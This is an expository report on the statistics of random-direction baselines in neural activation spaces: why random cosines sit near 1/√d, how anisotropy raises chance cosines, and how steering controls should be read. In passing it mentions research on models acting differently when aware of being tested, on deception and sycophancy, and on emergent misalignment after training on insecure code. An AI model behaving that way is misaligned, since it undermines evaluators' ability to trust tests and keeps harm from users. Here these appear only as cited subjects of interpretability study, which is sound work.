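# Concentration of measure in neural activation spaces, and why random-direction baselines sit near zero

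## What does it mean to compare a direction with a random one?

Interpretability research tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. For language models, much of that work studies directions in the space of a model's internal states. A researcher picks a direction, gives it a name such as "refusal" or "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear), and offers measurements to support the name. Such a measurement means little alone, so researchers usually compare it with the same measurement on a randomly drawn direction. This report is about what that comparison can and cannot establish.

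The results are used in safety work. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6, it suppressed vectors related to the model's awareness of being tested, then measured the effect on alignment tests, according to the system card passage quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*. Conclusions from such an experiment are only as reliable as the evidence that the vectors represent this awareness.

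### Activations and directions

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called the activation, for each token. The architecture fixes d, the length of this list. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives d = 4,096 for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 3,584 for Qwen2.5 7B, which are all fairly small open models. Just as two numbers locate a point on a map, 4,096 numbers locate a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where lengths and angles follow the same formulas as in two dimensions.

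Most of the activations in this literature come from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the running sum of the vector the network first looks up for each token and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its own output to it. Rotating the whole space, along with all the matrices that act on it, would therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged. So in principle no coordinate is special, and there is no reason to expect a concept to lie along a coordinate axis rather than any other direction.

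A direction here means a vector of length one. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes this view as a vector's orientation carrying the meaning and its magnitude carrying the intensity. The methods for finding directions will run whether or not the hypothesis is true.

The most common recipe is the mean difference. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 prompts, each with a sycophantic answer and an opposed one. The model processes both versions, and the researcher records the residual-stream activation at the answer, subtracts the second activation from the first, and averages the 900 differences:

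v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Dividing v by its length gives the mean-difference direction. Subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, such as topic and format, and averaging shrinks whatever varies randomly from pair to pair. Any consistent difference remains, including unintended ones. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) provides an example. An instruction to reason as a Kantian differs from a neutral instruction both in requiring an ethical framework and in specifying which one. The mean difference is the sum of these two differences.

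The recipe also produces a direction even if a researcher labels the examples by tossing a coin, because two finite samples practically never have identical averages.

Some directions come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a contrast. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary can hold many thousands of entries, but only a handful are active on any given token. Researchers name an entry after training, usually by reading the texts on which it is active.

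### What researchers measure

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

Projection compares an activation with a direction by taking the inner product of the activation and the direction's unit vector. This reduces the activation's 4,096 numbers to one, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction. If projections on a "sycophancy" direction are high for sycophantic answers and low for others, the direction works as a detector.

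The share of variance a direction captures depends on the covariance of the activations. When d = 2, each activation is a point on a plane. If the points form a round cloud, they spread equally in all directions, and the data are isotropic. But the cloud might instead be shaped like a cigar, slanting from lower left to upper right. The covariance matrix describes this shape in a two-by-two table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two coordinates, say 5 and 5, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much the coordinates rise and fall together, say 4. The eigenvectors of this matrix point along the long and short axes of the cigar, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them, here 9 and 1. Both pairs of variances add up to 10, so a direction along the cigar's length captures 90% of the variance, and a horizontal one captures 50%. A 4,096-dimensional layer has 4,096 eigenvalues,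 and the principal components are the eigenvectors ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

People also use the phrase for something slightly different, namely how much of a given direction lies within a few principal components. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) took the top ten components for sycophantic agreement and the top ten for agreement with facts, and compared how much of a steering direction each set captured. The two shares were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.94. (A single vector has no variance, so the natural reading is a share of its squared length.)

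All of these can be computed from stored numbers, but measuring the change in output requires intervening on the model as it runs. To steer the model, a researcher adds a vector to its residual stream. To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts from each activation its projection along that direction. Raj then measures the probability that the model gives to the sycophantic answer out of two. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, instead moved activations a set distance along a unit direction and computed the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Unlike a behaviour score, which measures only the kind of change the researcher was looking for, it detects any change in the prediction.

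### Nulls, p-values and effect sizes

A direction can be badly misleading if nobody checks it against chance. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) wanted to predict from the residual stream whether a model was about to give up a correct answer because the user had pushed back. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 52 episodes from 13 questions, a mean-difference direction separated caving from holding firm with an AUROC of 0.81. (AUROC is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the layer has 1,536 dimensions, and with so few examples in so many dimensions, a mean difference will separate the examples it was computed from under almost any labelling, even a meaningless one. When they built the direction on some questions and scored it on others, the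 AUROC dropped to 0.53.

They also ran a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present. The same procedure reached 1.000 when applied to whether the prompt contained any pushback, so the method can find a direction when there is one.

To find out what scores their procedure produces when the claimed relation is absent, they shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and re-ran the whole analysis on the full sample. These scores form a null distribution. For Qwen, the null scores averaged 0.504, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The best real score was 0.582, slightly above 0.574, which is two standard deviations above the null average.

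A p-value expresses the same comparison as a probability, that of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null were true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a brain-imaging study that found "emotional" responses in a dead fish, gives the formula for a null built by simulation. With B draws from the null,

p = (1 + number of null values at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

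The smallest p-value that 20 draws can produce is 1/21, about 0.048. With 100 draws it is about 0.0099.

An effect size, unlike a p-value, measures how large a result is, either in its own units or in standard deviations of the null. Aamir and Bin Adil had decided beforehand that a direction would need an AUROC of 0.70 to be useful for steering, so their 0.582 was too low even if the signal was real. Effect sizes also depend on the choice of null, so a claim that a result is "better than chance" is incomplete unless it specifies the null. *The Dead Salmons* describes detectors for positive and negative film reviews, fitted to each layer of the language model BERT. Every layer beat random guessing by a large margin, but none differed significantly from copies of BERT with random weights, which have learned nothing.

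### Random vectors of equal length

The most common null for a direction is a random vector of the same length. Researchers draw d independent numbers from a bell curve and rescale the resulting vector to the length of the real one, which makes every direction equally likely. They then repeat the measurement with the random vector. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) calls this control the standard evidence for crediting a steering effect to a concept.

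A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, if only by garbling it. So when a steering vector changes behaviour, we compare it with a random one to check whether any vector would have done the same.

Random directions sometimes work about as well as a learned one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports attempts to steer a model away from making things up. Without steering, a judge gave the model an average deception score of 6.2. Subtracting one learned direction at the highest strength lowered the score to 3.7, but six random directions at that strength gave scores from 3.1 to 11.8, so at least one of them did better. At a third of that strength, the learned direction lowered the score to 1.0, and none of the random ones got below 4.5. The random directions therefore give reason to trust the result at the lower strength more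 than the one at the highest.

The comparison also changes how much of a result can be attributed to a vector's direction. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), a model scored 65.87 on a multilingual mathematics test with vectors built for particular languages and 62.43 with random vectors of equal length. The 3.4-point difference is attributable to the direction, and the rest would have come with any vector of that length.

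Studies vary widely in how many random vectors they use. Raj drew 20 for each of 109 steering settings, and Xu and Sun used ten. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used one, which by itself shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The learned direction shifted it much more, and the difference is highly significant across 100 matched random seeds, but those seeds vary the generated text, not the direction. A test comparing the learned direction with random directions in general cannot give a p-value below one half with a single draw, or below one seventh with six. The paper acknowledges that one random direction is a limited control.

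In Raj's experiments, learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the effect of random vectors stayed near zero. Raj rightly draws the modest conclusion that the size of the perturbation alone cannot explain the effect. Xu and Sun object that a vector can outperform random vectors while working through a related behaviour rather than the one it is named after. Luo and colleagues add that nearly all random vectors in these activation spaces are close to perpendicular to the one being tested, so the control samples a narrow set of alternatives.

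### A cosine of 0.08

When researchers compare directions without steering the model, they also have to ask whether two random vectors would have had a similar cosine. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses cosines between behaviour directions as part of its case that a model encodes sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise separately. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares a steering direction with its counterparts at other layers, and finds that the absolute cosine falls from about 0.5 at two layers apart to near a "random floor" at eight.

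The rest of this report uses an invented example. A researcher builds two mean-difference directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, one for sycophancy and one for refusal. Their cosine similarity is 0.08, and the researcher wants to know whether that is large.

A cosine of 0.08 looks close to zero on the scale from −1 to 1. The angle between the two directions is about 85.4 degrees, close to a right angle, and only 0.64% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other. Published values can be much larger. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built directions for the same behaviour from two kinds of contrast data and found cosines of 0.80 in one model, 0.26 in another and −0.01 in a third. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found an average cosine of −0.22 between directions for truthfulness and sycophancy,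 and described them as partially overlapping "yet largely separable". By that standard, a researcher who found 0.08 might feel justified in concluding that the model represents sycophancy and refusal separately.

This isn't obviously right, because the −0.22 comes from individual attention heads, which work in much smaller spaces than the residual stream, and the same cosine can mean different things in spaces of different size. A cosine in the researcher's layer is a sum of 4,096 products, and for unrelated vectors the positive and negative products should mostly cancel. We can't tell from the 0.08 alone whether they would cancel to about that value or to something much smaller.

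"Unrelated" could mean two directions drawn at random, or it could mean two mean differences for concepts that have nothing to do with each other, taken from the same model at the same layer. Activations there may spread much further along some axes than others, so a cosine of 0.08 may be unusual against one baseline but not the other. Random directions are the easier case because their cosines follow from geometry alone.

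## Why are random directions nearly orthogonal to everything?

The squared coordinates of a vector of length one add up to 1. In three dimensions each squared coordinate averages a third, so a random direction usually has a sizeable component along any axis. In 4,096 dimensions the average is about 0.0002. Any direction can serve as an axis, so a random direction has only a tiny component along whichever one we choose beforehand and is nearly at a right angle to it.

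### The 1/√d law

Let v be a fixed unit vector in d dimensions and u a random unit vector, equally likely to point in any direction. Their cosine is their inner product. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) derives the typical size of this cosine from symmetry alone.

Rotating the whole space leaves every inner product unchanged, and u is still equally likely to point anywhere afterwards. So we can rotate until v lies along the first axis, at (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. Because u has length one,

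u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

No coordinate is special, so all d squares have the same average, 1/d. The average of u₁ is 0, because u and −u are equally likely. The variance of u₁ is therefore 1/d, and its standard deviation is 1/√d. For the 384-dimensional text representations that Kopteva studied, the standard deviation is 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees on either side of a right angle. In 4,096 dimensions, it is 1/64, or 0.0156.

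Adding up the 4,096 products in a cosine gives the same figure. A unit vector's coordinates are typically about 1/64 in size, so each product is typically about 1/4,096 in size. If all the products were positive, they would add up to roughly 1. But their signs are random, and a sum of n terms with random signs typically grows only as √n, so the total is about 64/4,096, or 1/64.

Only u has to be random. The fixed vector v can be a refusal direction, a principal component, a coordinate axis or anything else, as long as nobody chose it by looking at u. (For any given u there are plenty of directions that are not orthogonal to it, beginning with u itself.)

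The independence of u and v matters as much as the dimension. Kopteva divided posts from a social platform for AI agents into three groups by age, averaged the representations in each group, and subtracted the overall average from each. The three resulting vectors nearly sum to zero. If they also have the same length a, then each is minus the sum of the other two, so a² = 2a² + 2(r · s) for any two of them, r and s. Their inner product must be −a²/2 and their cosine −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees, whether the space has two dimensions or 384. Kopteva found angles near 120 degrees and rightly treated them as a product of the subtraction, not as evidence about the posts. Interpretability researchers can create a similar dependence by subtracting the same neutral examples when they build two mean-difference directions.

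### The exact distribution

The standard deviation gives the typical size of a cosine. To find out how rare a cosine of 0.08 is, we need the whole distribution. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026), a paper on protecting private data with random noise, gives the density of the cosine t as

f(t) = C (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), for t between −1 and 1

where C = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) makes the total probability 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

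The exponent comes from a geometric argument in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023). On a globe with v pointing to the north pole, the directions whose cosine with v lies between t and t + dt form a thin belt between two lines of latitude. The belt is a circle of radius √(1 − t²). In d dimensions it is a (d − 2)-dimensional sphere of that radius, so its size is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). Because the surface slopes, the belt is wider than its height dt by a factor of 1/√(1 − t²). Multiplying the size by this factor gives the exponent (d − 3)/2.

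When d = 3, the exponent is 0 and the density is flat. The belts get shorter near the poles, but the slope makes them wider by exactly enough to compensate. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) traces this fact back to Archimedes. A random direction in ordinary space is therefore as likely to have a cosine between 0.9 and 1 as between 0 and 0.1. Near-orthogonality seems odd at first, perhaps because we don't see it in ordinary space. When d = 4,096, the exponent is 2,046.5, and the density at t = 0.08 is about two millionths of the density at zero.

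*Asymptotic Behaviour for Isotropic Pearson Random Walks* (2026) obtains the same density for a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers divided by its length. Interpretability researchers draw their random vectors this way, so the formula applies to their controls. Rescaling such a vector to match a steering vector's length doesn't change its angles with other vectors.

For large d, the factor (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) is very close to exp(−dt²/2), a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d. Klartag bounds the error in the resulting probabilities by a constant divided by d, and credits the observation to a 1914 book by Émile Borel, who needed it for the kinetic theory of gases. Under this approximation, about 95% of random cosines lie within two standard deviations of zero. Their mean absolute value is about √(2/(πd)), so results reported as absolute cosines have a chance baseline slightly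 above zero.

The bell curve is an approximation, and it is useful to have a guarantee as well. For any t between 0 and 1,

P(|cos(u, v)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2)

Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, proves this by comparing volumes. The directions with a cosine of at least t form a cap around v. The cone joining this cap to the center of the sphere fills the same fraction of the solid ball as the cap covers of the sphere. If t is at most 1/√2, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²). Volume in d dimensions scales as the radius to the power d, so the fraction is at most (1 − t²)^(d/2), which is less than exp(−dt²/2). Doubling this bound accounts for the cap on the opposite side.

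The table gives figures for five different numbers of dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, several open models in this literature have 4,096, and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120. The last column comes from the exact density.

| Dimensions (d) | Standard deviation (1/√d) | Mean absolute cosine | Absolute cosine that 5% of random directions exceed | Chance of an absolute cosine of 0.08 or more |
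|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.196 | 43% |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 2.7% |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 0.031 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 5,120 | 0.0140 | 0.0112 | 0.027 | 1 in 100 million |

In three dimensions √(2/(πd)) gives 0.461 instead of the exact 0.5, but from 100 dimensions upward it is accurate to within 0.3%. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many dimensions, while the chance of exceeding a fixed value such as 0.08 falls exponentially with dimension.

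Because large cosines are so rare, a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of directions that are all nearly perpendicular to one another. Frankl and Maehara (1990), in *Some Geometric Applications of the Beta Distribution*, proved that the number grows exponentially with the dimension. Only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular in a 4,096-dimensional space. But if we drew 10¹⁷ directions at random, the bound above puts the chance that any two had an absolute cosine over 0.2 at less than 3%. (The largest of K random cosines does creep upward with K, roughly as √(2 ln K / d), as Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, derives.)

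### Lévy's result for other measurements

A cosine is only one of the things a researcher might measure for a random direction. Paul Lévy's work on the sphere covers a much wider class. Take any function f that assigns a number to each direction, and suppose it is never steeper than 1, so that for any two directions x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|

Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. In Ball's form of the bound, the fraction of the sphere on which f differs from its median M by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). Concentration of measure here means that in a high-dimensional space f is nearly constant over almost the whole sphere, even though its values at opposite points can differ by as much as 2.

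The proof uses Lévy's theorem that, among all sets covering half of the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when every point within a distance ε is added. The part left outside the enlarged hemisphere is a cap, which the cap bound shows is tiny, and any other set covering half of the sphere leaves at most that much outside. The directions where f is at most M form such a set. Points within ε of it have values of at most M + ε, because f is not steep enough to exceed that. So f exceeds M + ε only on a tiny part of the sphere, and the same argument works for values below M − ε.

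The cosine with a fixed v is 1-Lipschitz with a median of 0, so its tail bound is a special case of concentration for Lipschitz functions. Klartag explains geometrically that most of the sphere lies within roughly 1/√d of the equator perpendicular to v, and the same is true of every other equator. Ball gives a similar example for the solid ball. In 4,096 dimensions, a ball of volume 1 has a radius of about 15.5, but about 96% of its volume lies within 0.5 of any given flat slice through its center.

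Two details of Lévy's result matter for interpretability. First, M need not be zero. Random directions give nearly identical values of any measurement that changes gently enough with direction, but that value depends on the measurement, and for the cosine it is zero only because of symmetry. Second, the bound weakens as f gets steeper. If f can be as steep as L, the bound becomes 2 exp(−dε²/(2L²)), so in 4,096 dimensions a steepness of 64 cancels the benefit of the dimension altogether. A language model's behavior is not guaranteed to change gently as the direction of a large steering vector changes. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, the six random directions had widely different effects at full strength, which could not happen if the effect were nearly constant across directions. So the geometry of the sphere does not by itself put a random steering baseline near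 zero.

According to *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs*, a doctoral thesis, the connection between Lévy's discovery and the inequalities that probability theorists used remained obscure for many years, until papers by Amir and Milman and by Gromov and Milman revived interest. Ball credits Vitali Milman with bringing the phenomenon into convex geometry. In 1971 Milman used it for a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem, which states that every symmetric convex body in many dimensions, even a cube, has slices that are almost perfectly round once the body has been suitably stretched. Milman used the fact that a body's norm, which measures how far its surface lies from the center in each direction, is a Lipschitz function on the sphere. The norm is therefore nearly constant in most directions, so a randomly chosen slice has a good chance of being nearly round. Dvoretzky's original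 proof gave round slices of about √(log n) dimensions in an n-dimensional body, and Milman's raised this to about log n, which is the best possible in general.

### Random subspaces and shares of variance

Researchers often work with several directions at once, such as the top ten principal components. Projecting a vector onto the k-dimensional subspace spanned by these directions keeps only the part of the vector that lies in the subspace. For a random unit vector u, we can rotate the space so that the first k coordinate axes span the subspace. The squared length of the projection is then u₁² + … + u_k², and each term averages 1/d, so the average is k/d. By the same symmetry, projecting a fixed vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace keeps k/d of its squared length on average.

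Frankl and Maehara give this share's distribution as a beta distribution (a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1) with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. For ten components in a 4,096-dimensional layer, the mean share is 0.24% and the standard deviation is 0.11 percentage points. A steering direction with 1% of its squared length in the top ten components would have about four times the average share for a random direction.

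Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used k/d as a chance level. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice on the same responses, once with the author described beforehand as reckless and once as cautious. Nadaf then used the differences in activations to extract a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. On average, 51.3% of the squared length of one domain's directions fell inside another domain's subspace. This is 657 times the overlap expected between two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, which is 4/5,120, or 0.078%. A simulation confirmed this chance level.

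That multiple is a poorer guide than the overlap itself to how much two subspaces have in common, because chance is so low in a space of this size that any visible overlap will be hundreds of times above it. Nadaf built subspaces in the same way for contrasts in writing style and in topic, and their overlaps across domains were 0.801 and 0.455, or about 1,025 and 582 times chance. Nadaf also compared an eight-dimensional persona core with an eight-dimensional style core and found an overlap of 0.182. That is more than 100 times the chance level of 8/5,120, yet Nadaf reasonably treats it as evidence that the persona core is mostly distinct from style, since about 82% of it lies outside the style core.

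Shares of variance follow a similar rule. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, and write u in terms of its eigenvectors. The variance of the activations along u is

λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + … + λ_d u_d²

Each u² averages 1/d, so the variance along a random direction averages the total variance divided by d, whatever the shape of the data. A random direction captures an average of 50% of the variance in the two-dimensional cigar-shaped example and 0.024% in a 4,096-dimensional layer. The shape does affect how much this share varies from one random direction to another. That variation depends on the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions.

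### Why the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not conflict with this

Projecting a vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace discards nearly all of it when k is much smaller than d. Yet the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984, is usually summarized as the claim that random projections preserve distances. It states that we can map N points from a space of any dimension into k dimensions and preserve each distance between them to within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that k is at least of the order of (log N)/ε². This condition does not depend on d. The usual proof maps the points with a random projection.

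The two facts are consistent because the proof also rescales the projected activations. Suppose we project 4,096-dimensional activations onto a random 400-dimensional subspace. On average, the projection keeps 400/4,096 of the squared distance between any two activations, so distances shrink to about √(400/4,096), or 31%, of their original size. Multiplying the projected activations by √(4,096/400), or about 3.2, restores the distances.

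This works only if all the distances shrink by nearly the same factor, which they do because of concentration of measure. With 400 dimensions, the surviving squared length follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 6.7% of its mean, so a typical distance is off by about 3.4% after rescaling. The chance of a large error falls exponentially with k, while the number of pairs of points grows only as N², so a k proportional to log N is enough to keep every pair within the allowed error.

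With a single random direction, k = 1, the standard deviation of the squared length after projection is about 141% of its mean. Multiplying the projection by √d still gives the right squared distance on average, but the estimate for any particular pair is very unreliable. So a random subspace of a few hundred dimensions can retain most of the geometry of a set of activations, while one random direction retains almost none of it.

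### Why most projections look Gaussian

Researchers often project activations onto a direction and plot the values as a histogram. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, showed that most such histograms look like a bell curve for any data that meet suitable conditions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) quantified how close the match is for a given number of points and dimensions.

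A histogram of the data's projections onto a random direction is close to a bell curve when most of the data vectors have nearly the same length and most pairs of them are nearly orthogonal. For fixed data points and a random direction, the projection of each point is its length times a random cosine, and this product follows a bell curve of width (length)/√d. Points of equal length therefore have the same bell curve. If they are also nearly orthogonal, their projections behave almost like independent draws from that curve, so the histogram of many points takes on its shape. If the lengths differ, the histogram is a mixture of bell curves of different widths, with a sharper peak and heavier tails.

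Highly structured data can still satisfy these conditions. For example, two clusters of activations in 4,096 dimensions might each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, with their centers 20 apart. Along the line joining the centers, a detector would separate the clusters without error. Along a random direction, the distance between the centers is typically 20/√4,096, or about 0.3. The two clusters together look like a single bell curve, and a detector using this direction would typically have an AUROC of about 0.59, or 0.41 if the direction pointed the other way.

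A featureless histogram along a random direction is therefore no evidence that the data lack structure. A random direction is also a very weak baseline for a learned direction that separates two groups of activations. In this example, a direction with a cosine of only 0.2 with the line between the centers would still separate them by four standard deviations.

### A check in ten billion dimensions

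Activation spaces have far fewer dimensions than a model's parameter space, where every weight is a coordinate. Nadaf needed a chance level for cosines in parameter space and tested the 1/√d law there.

Nadaf tested whether the first step of training on insecure code already pushes a model toward broad misalignment. The test used 195 pairs of answers to questions unrelated to code, with one misaligned and one aligned answer in each pair. For each pair, Nadaf computed the cosine between the first training step and the direction in parameter space that most rapidly increases the model's preference for the misaligned answer. As a control, Nadaf replaced the training step with a random vector that has +1 or −1 for each parameter.

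The 195 cosines with the random vector had a standard deviation of 8.56 × 10⁻⁶. If this equals 1/√d, then d is 1/(8.56 × 10⁻⁶)², or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰. Nadaf reports about 10¹⁰ trained parameters, so the 1/√d law fits well in a space with more than a million times as many dimensions as a typical layer.

The mean of the 195 cosines was 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.06 × 10⁻⁶. The interval excludes zero, probably because Nadaf compared the same random vector with all 195 directions and those directions share a component. Any chance overlap between the random vector and that component shifts all the cosines together. The interval reflects variation among the answers but not among random vectors, so it is too narrow for judging what mean a new random vector would give.

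Real training steps were far above this baseline. The first step on insecure code had an average cosine of 0.0194, more than 2,000 standard deviations from zero. But the first step on harmless chat reached 0.0235, and a version of the insecure-code data with mismatched prompts and answers reached 0.0317. Evidently, a direction only has to be computed from real text to beat the random vector by a factor of thousands. Nadaf therefore bases the claim about intent on the much smaller difference of about 0.0014 between insecure code and the same code presented as educational material.

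### How unusual is 0.08?

The cosine between random directions in a 4,096-dimensional layer has a standard deviation of 0.0156, so the cosine of 0.08 between the sycophancy and refusal directions is 5.12 standard deviations from zero. A random direction would come this close to a given direction, or to its opposite, about once in 3.4 million draws. The cruder tail bound gives an upper limit of about 4 in a million.

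Random directions in this layer typically form an angle within a degree of 90. The angle of 85.4 degrees is far outside the normal range, which suggests that the two directions are related.

Dimension also affects how 0.08 compares with published values. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports a cosine of −0.22 between truthfulness and sycophancy directions, which is nearly three times as large in magnitude. But attention heads commonly have 128 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.088, so a single cosine of −0.22 would be only 2.5 standard deviations from zero. The 0.08 is more surprising relative to random directions, although the published figure is an average over heads, which is less likely to reach −0.22 by chance than a single cosine is.

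The comparisons so far set the 0.08 only against directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. If activations in the layer vary mostly along a few axes, mean differences will tend to lie along those axes, even for unrelated concepts. The cosines between those differences could easily have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.0156, which would make 0.08 unremarkable.

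## How does the uneven shape of real activations change what counts as chance?

The cosine between a uniformly random direction and any fixed direction in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.0156, whatever the shape of the activations, because the derivation doesn't use the data. Even if the activations varied almost entirely along one axis, a uniformly random direction would still be almost perpendicular to that axis.

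A sycophancy direction and a refusal direction both come from the model's activations, so neither is a uniformly random vector. The typical cosine between two unrelated vectors of this kind is about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. PR can't exceed d, the total number of dimensions, and is often far smaller.

Anisotropy raises the cosines between unrelated vectors from the data but not between uniformly random directions, so a baseline built from random directions is a poor guide to the cosines that unrelated concepts would produce.

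### The 1/√PR law

Let x and y be independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If we rotate the space so that its axes are the principal components, the coordinates of each vector are uncorrelated, and coordinate i has variance λᵢ, the i-th eigenvalue of Σ.

The inner product is x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d. Squaring it produces cross terms such as x₁y₁x₂y₂, which average zero because the coordinates are uncorrelated, and squares such as x₁²y₁², which average λ₁² because x and y are independent. So

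E[(x · y)²] = λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d² = tr(Σ²)

where E stands for the average and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared length of each vector averages λ₁ + … + λ_d, which is tr(Σ). Dividing by the average squared length of both vectors gives

E[cos²(x, y)] ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1/PR

For any symmetric distribution, the cosines are positive as often as negative, so they average zero and their standard deviation is about 1/√PR. If all d eigenvalues are equal, PR is d and the formula gives 1/√d again. If one axis holds all the variance, PR is 1 and every cosine is 1 or −1. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) describes PR values between these extremes as a number of equally active dimensions.

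By the same algebra, the average squared cosine between a fixed unit vector v and an activation is about the share of the variance along v. If v is drawn from the data, this share averages about 1/PR, compared with 1/d for a uniformly random direction. With a PR of 40 in 4,096 dimensions, that is 2.5% instead of 0.024%. A learned direction that captures 2% of the variance therefore captures about 80 times as much as a uniformly random direction, but less than random vectors with the data's covariance capture on average.

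PR also determines how much the share of variance captured varies from one uniformly random direction to the next. If PR is much smaller than d, the standard deviation of this share is about √(2/PR) times its mean. With a PR of 40, the standard deviation is about 22% of the mean, so nearly all uniformly random directions capture about 0.02% or 0.03% of the variance.

The law also applies to differences between the means of randomly chosen groups. If a researcher randomly splits activations into two groups of n and subtracts one mean from the other, the difference has covariance 2Σ/n. This is a constant multiple of Σ, so its PR is the same, and two such differences from independent splits have a typical cosine of about 1/√PR. Applying the law to two real but unrelated concepts requires the further assumption that their mean differences spread over the axes in the same proportions as the activations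 do. That won't be exactly true, but it is more realistic than assuming they spread over all axes equally.

### A small spectrum by hand

If a four-dimensional space has eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1, they add up to 10 and their squares add up to 36 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 42. PR is then 10²/42, so the space has about 2.4 effective dimensions. The formula gives a cosine spread of 0.65 for two vectors from the data, compared with 0.5 for uniformly random directions.

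A direction drawn from this distribution has about 60% of its squared length on the first axis, 20% on the second and 10% on each of the other two. The variance along it is roughly 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.2, or 42% of the total, which is 1/PR. A uniformly random direction captures 25% of the variance on average.

In a large space, a single strong axis can greatly widen the spread of cosines. Suppose one axis of a 4,096-dimensional layer holds 10% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The sum of the squared shares is 0.1² + 0.9²/4,095, or about 0.0102, so PR is 98. The cosine spread is 0.10, more than six times the isotropic value. Some researchers instead measure effective dimension by counting the principal components needed to reach 98% of the variance. That count would be about 4,000 here, nearly the same as in the isotropic case. PR is the right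 measure for cosines because the eigenvalues enter the derivation squared.

### The separate effect of a shared mean

The derivation assumes that the vectors average zero. Raw activations usually don't. Write each activation as m + z, where m is the mean over all inputs and z is the deviation from it. The inner product of two activations then averages |m|², and the squared length of each averages |m|² + tr(Σ), so the average cosine is about

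|m|² / (|m|² + tr Σ)

When activations have a nonzero mean, the average cosine between two unrelated activations is positive, and adding dimensions does not shrink it. If the mean is three times as long as a typical deviation from it, that average is 0.9.

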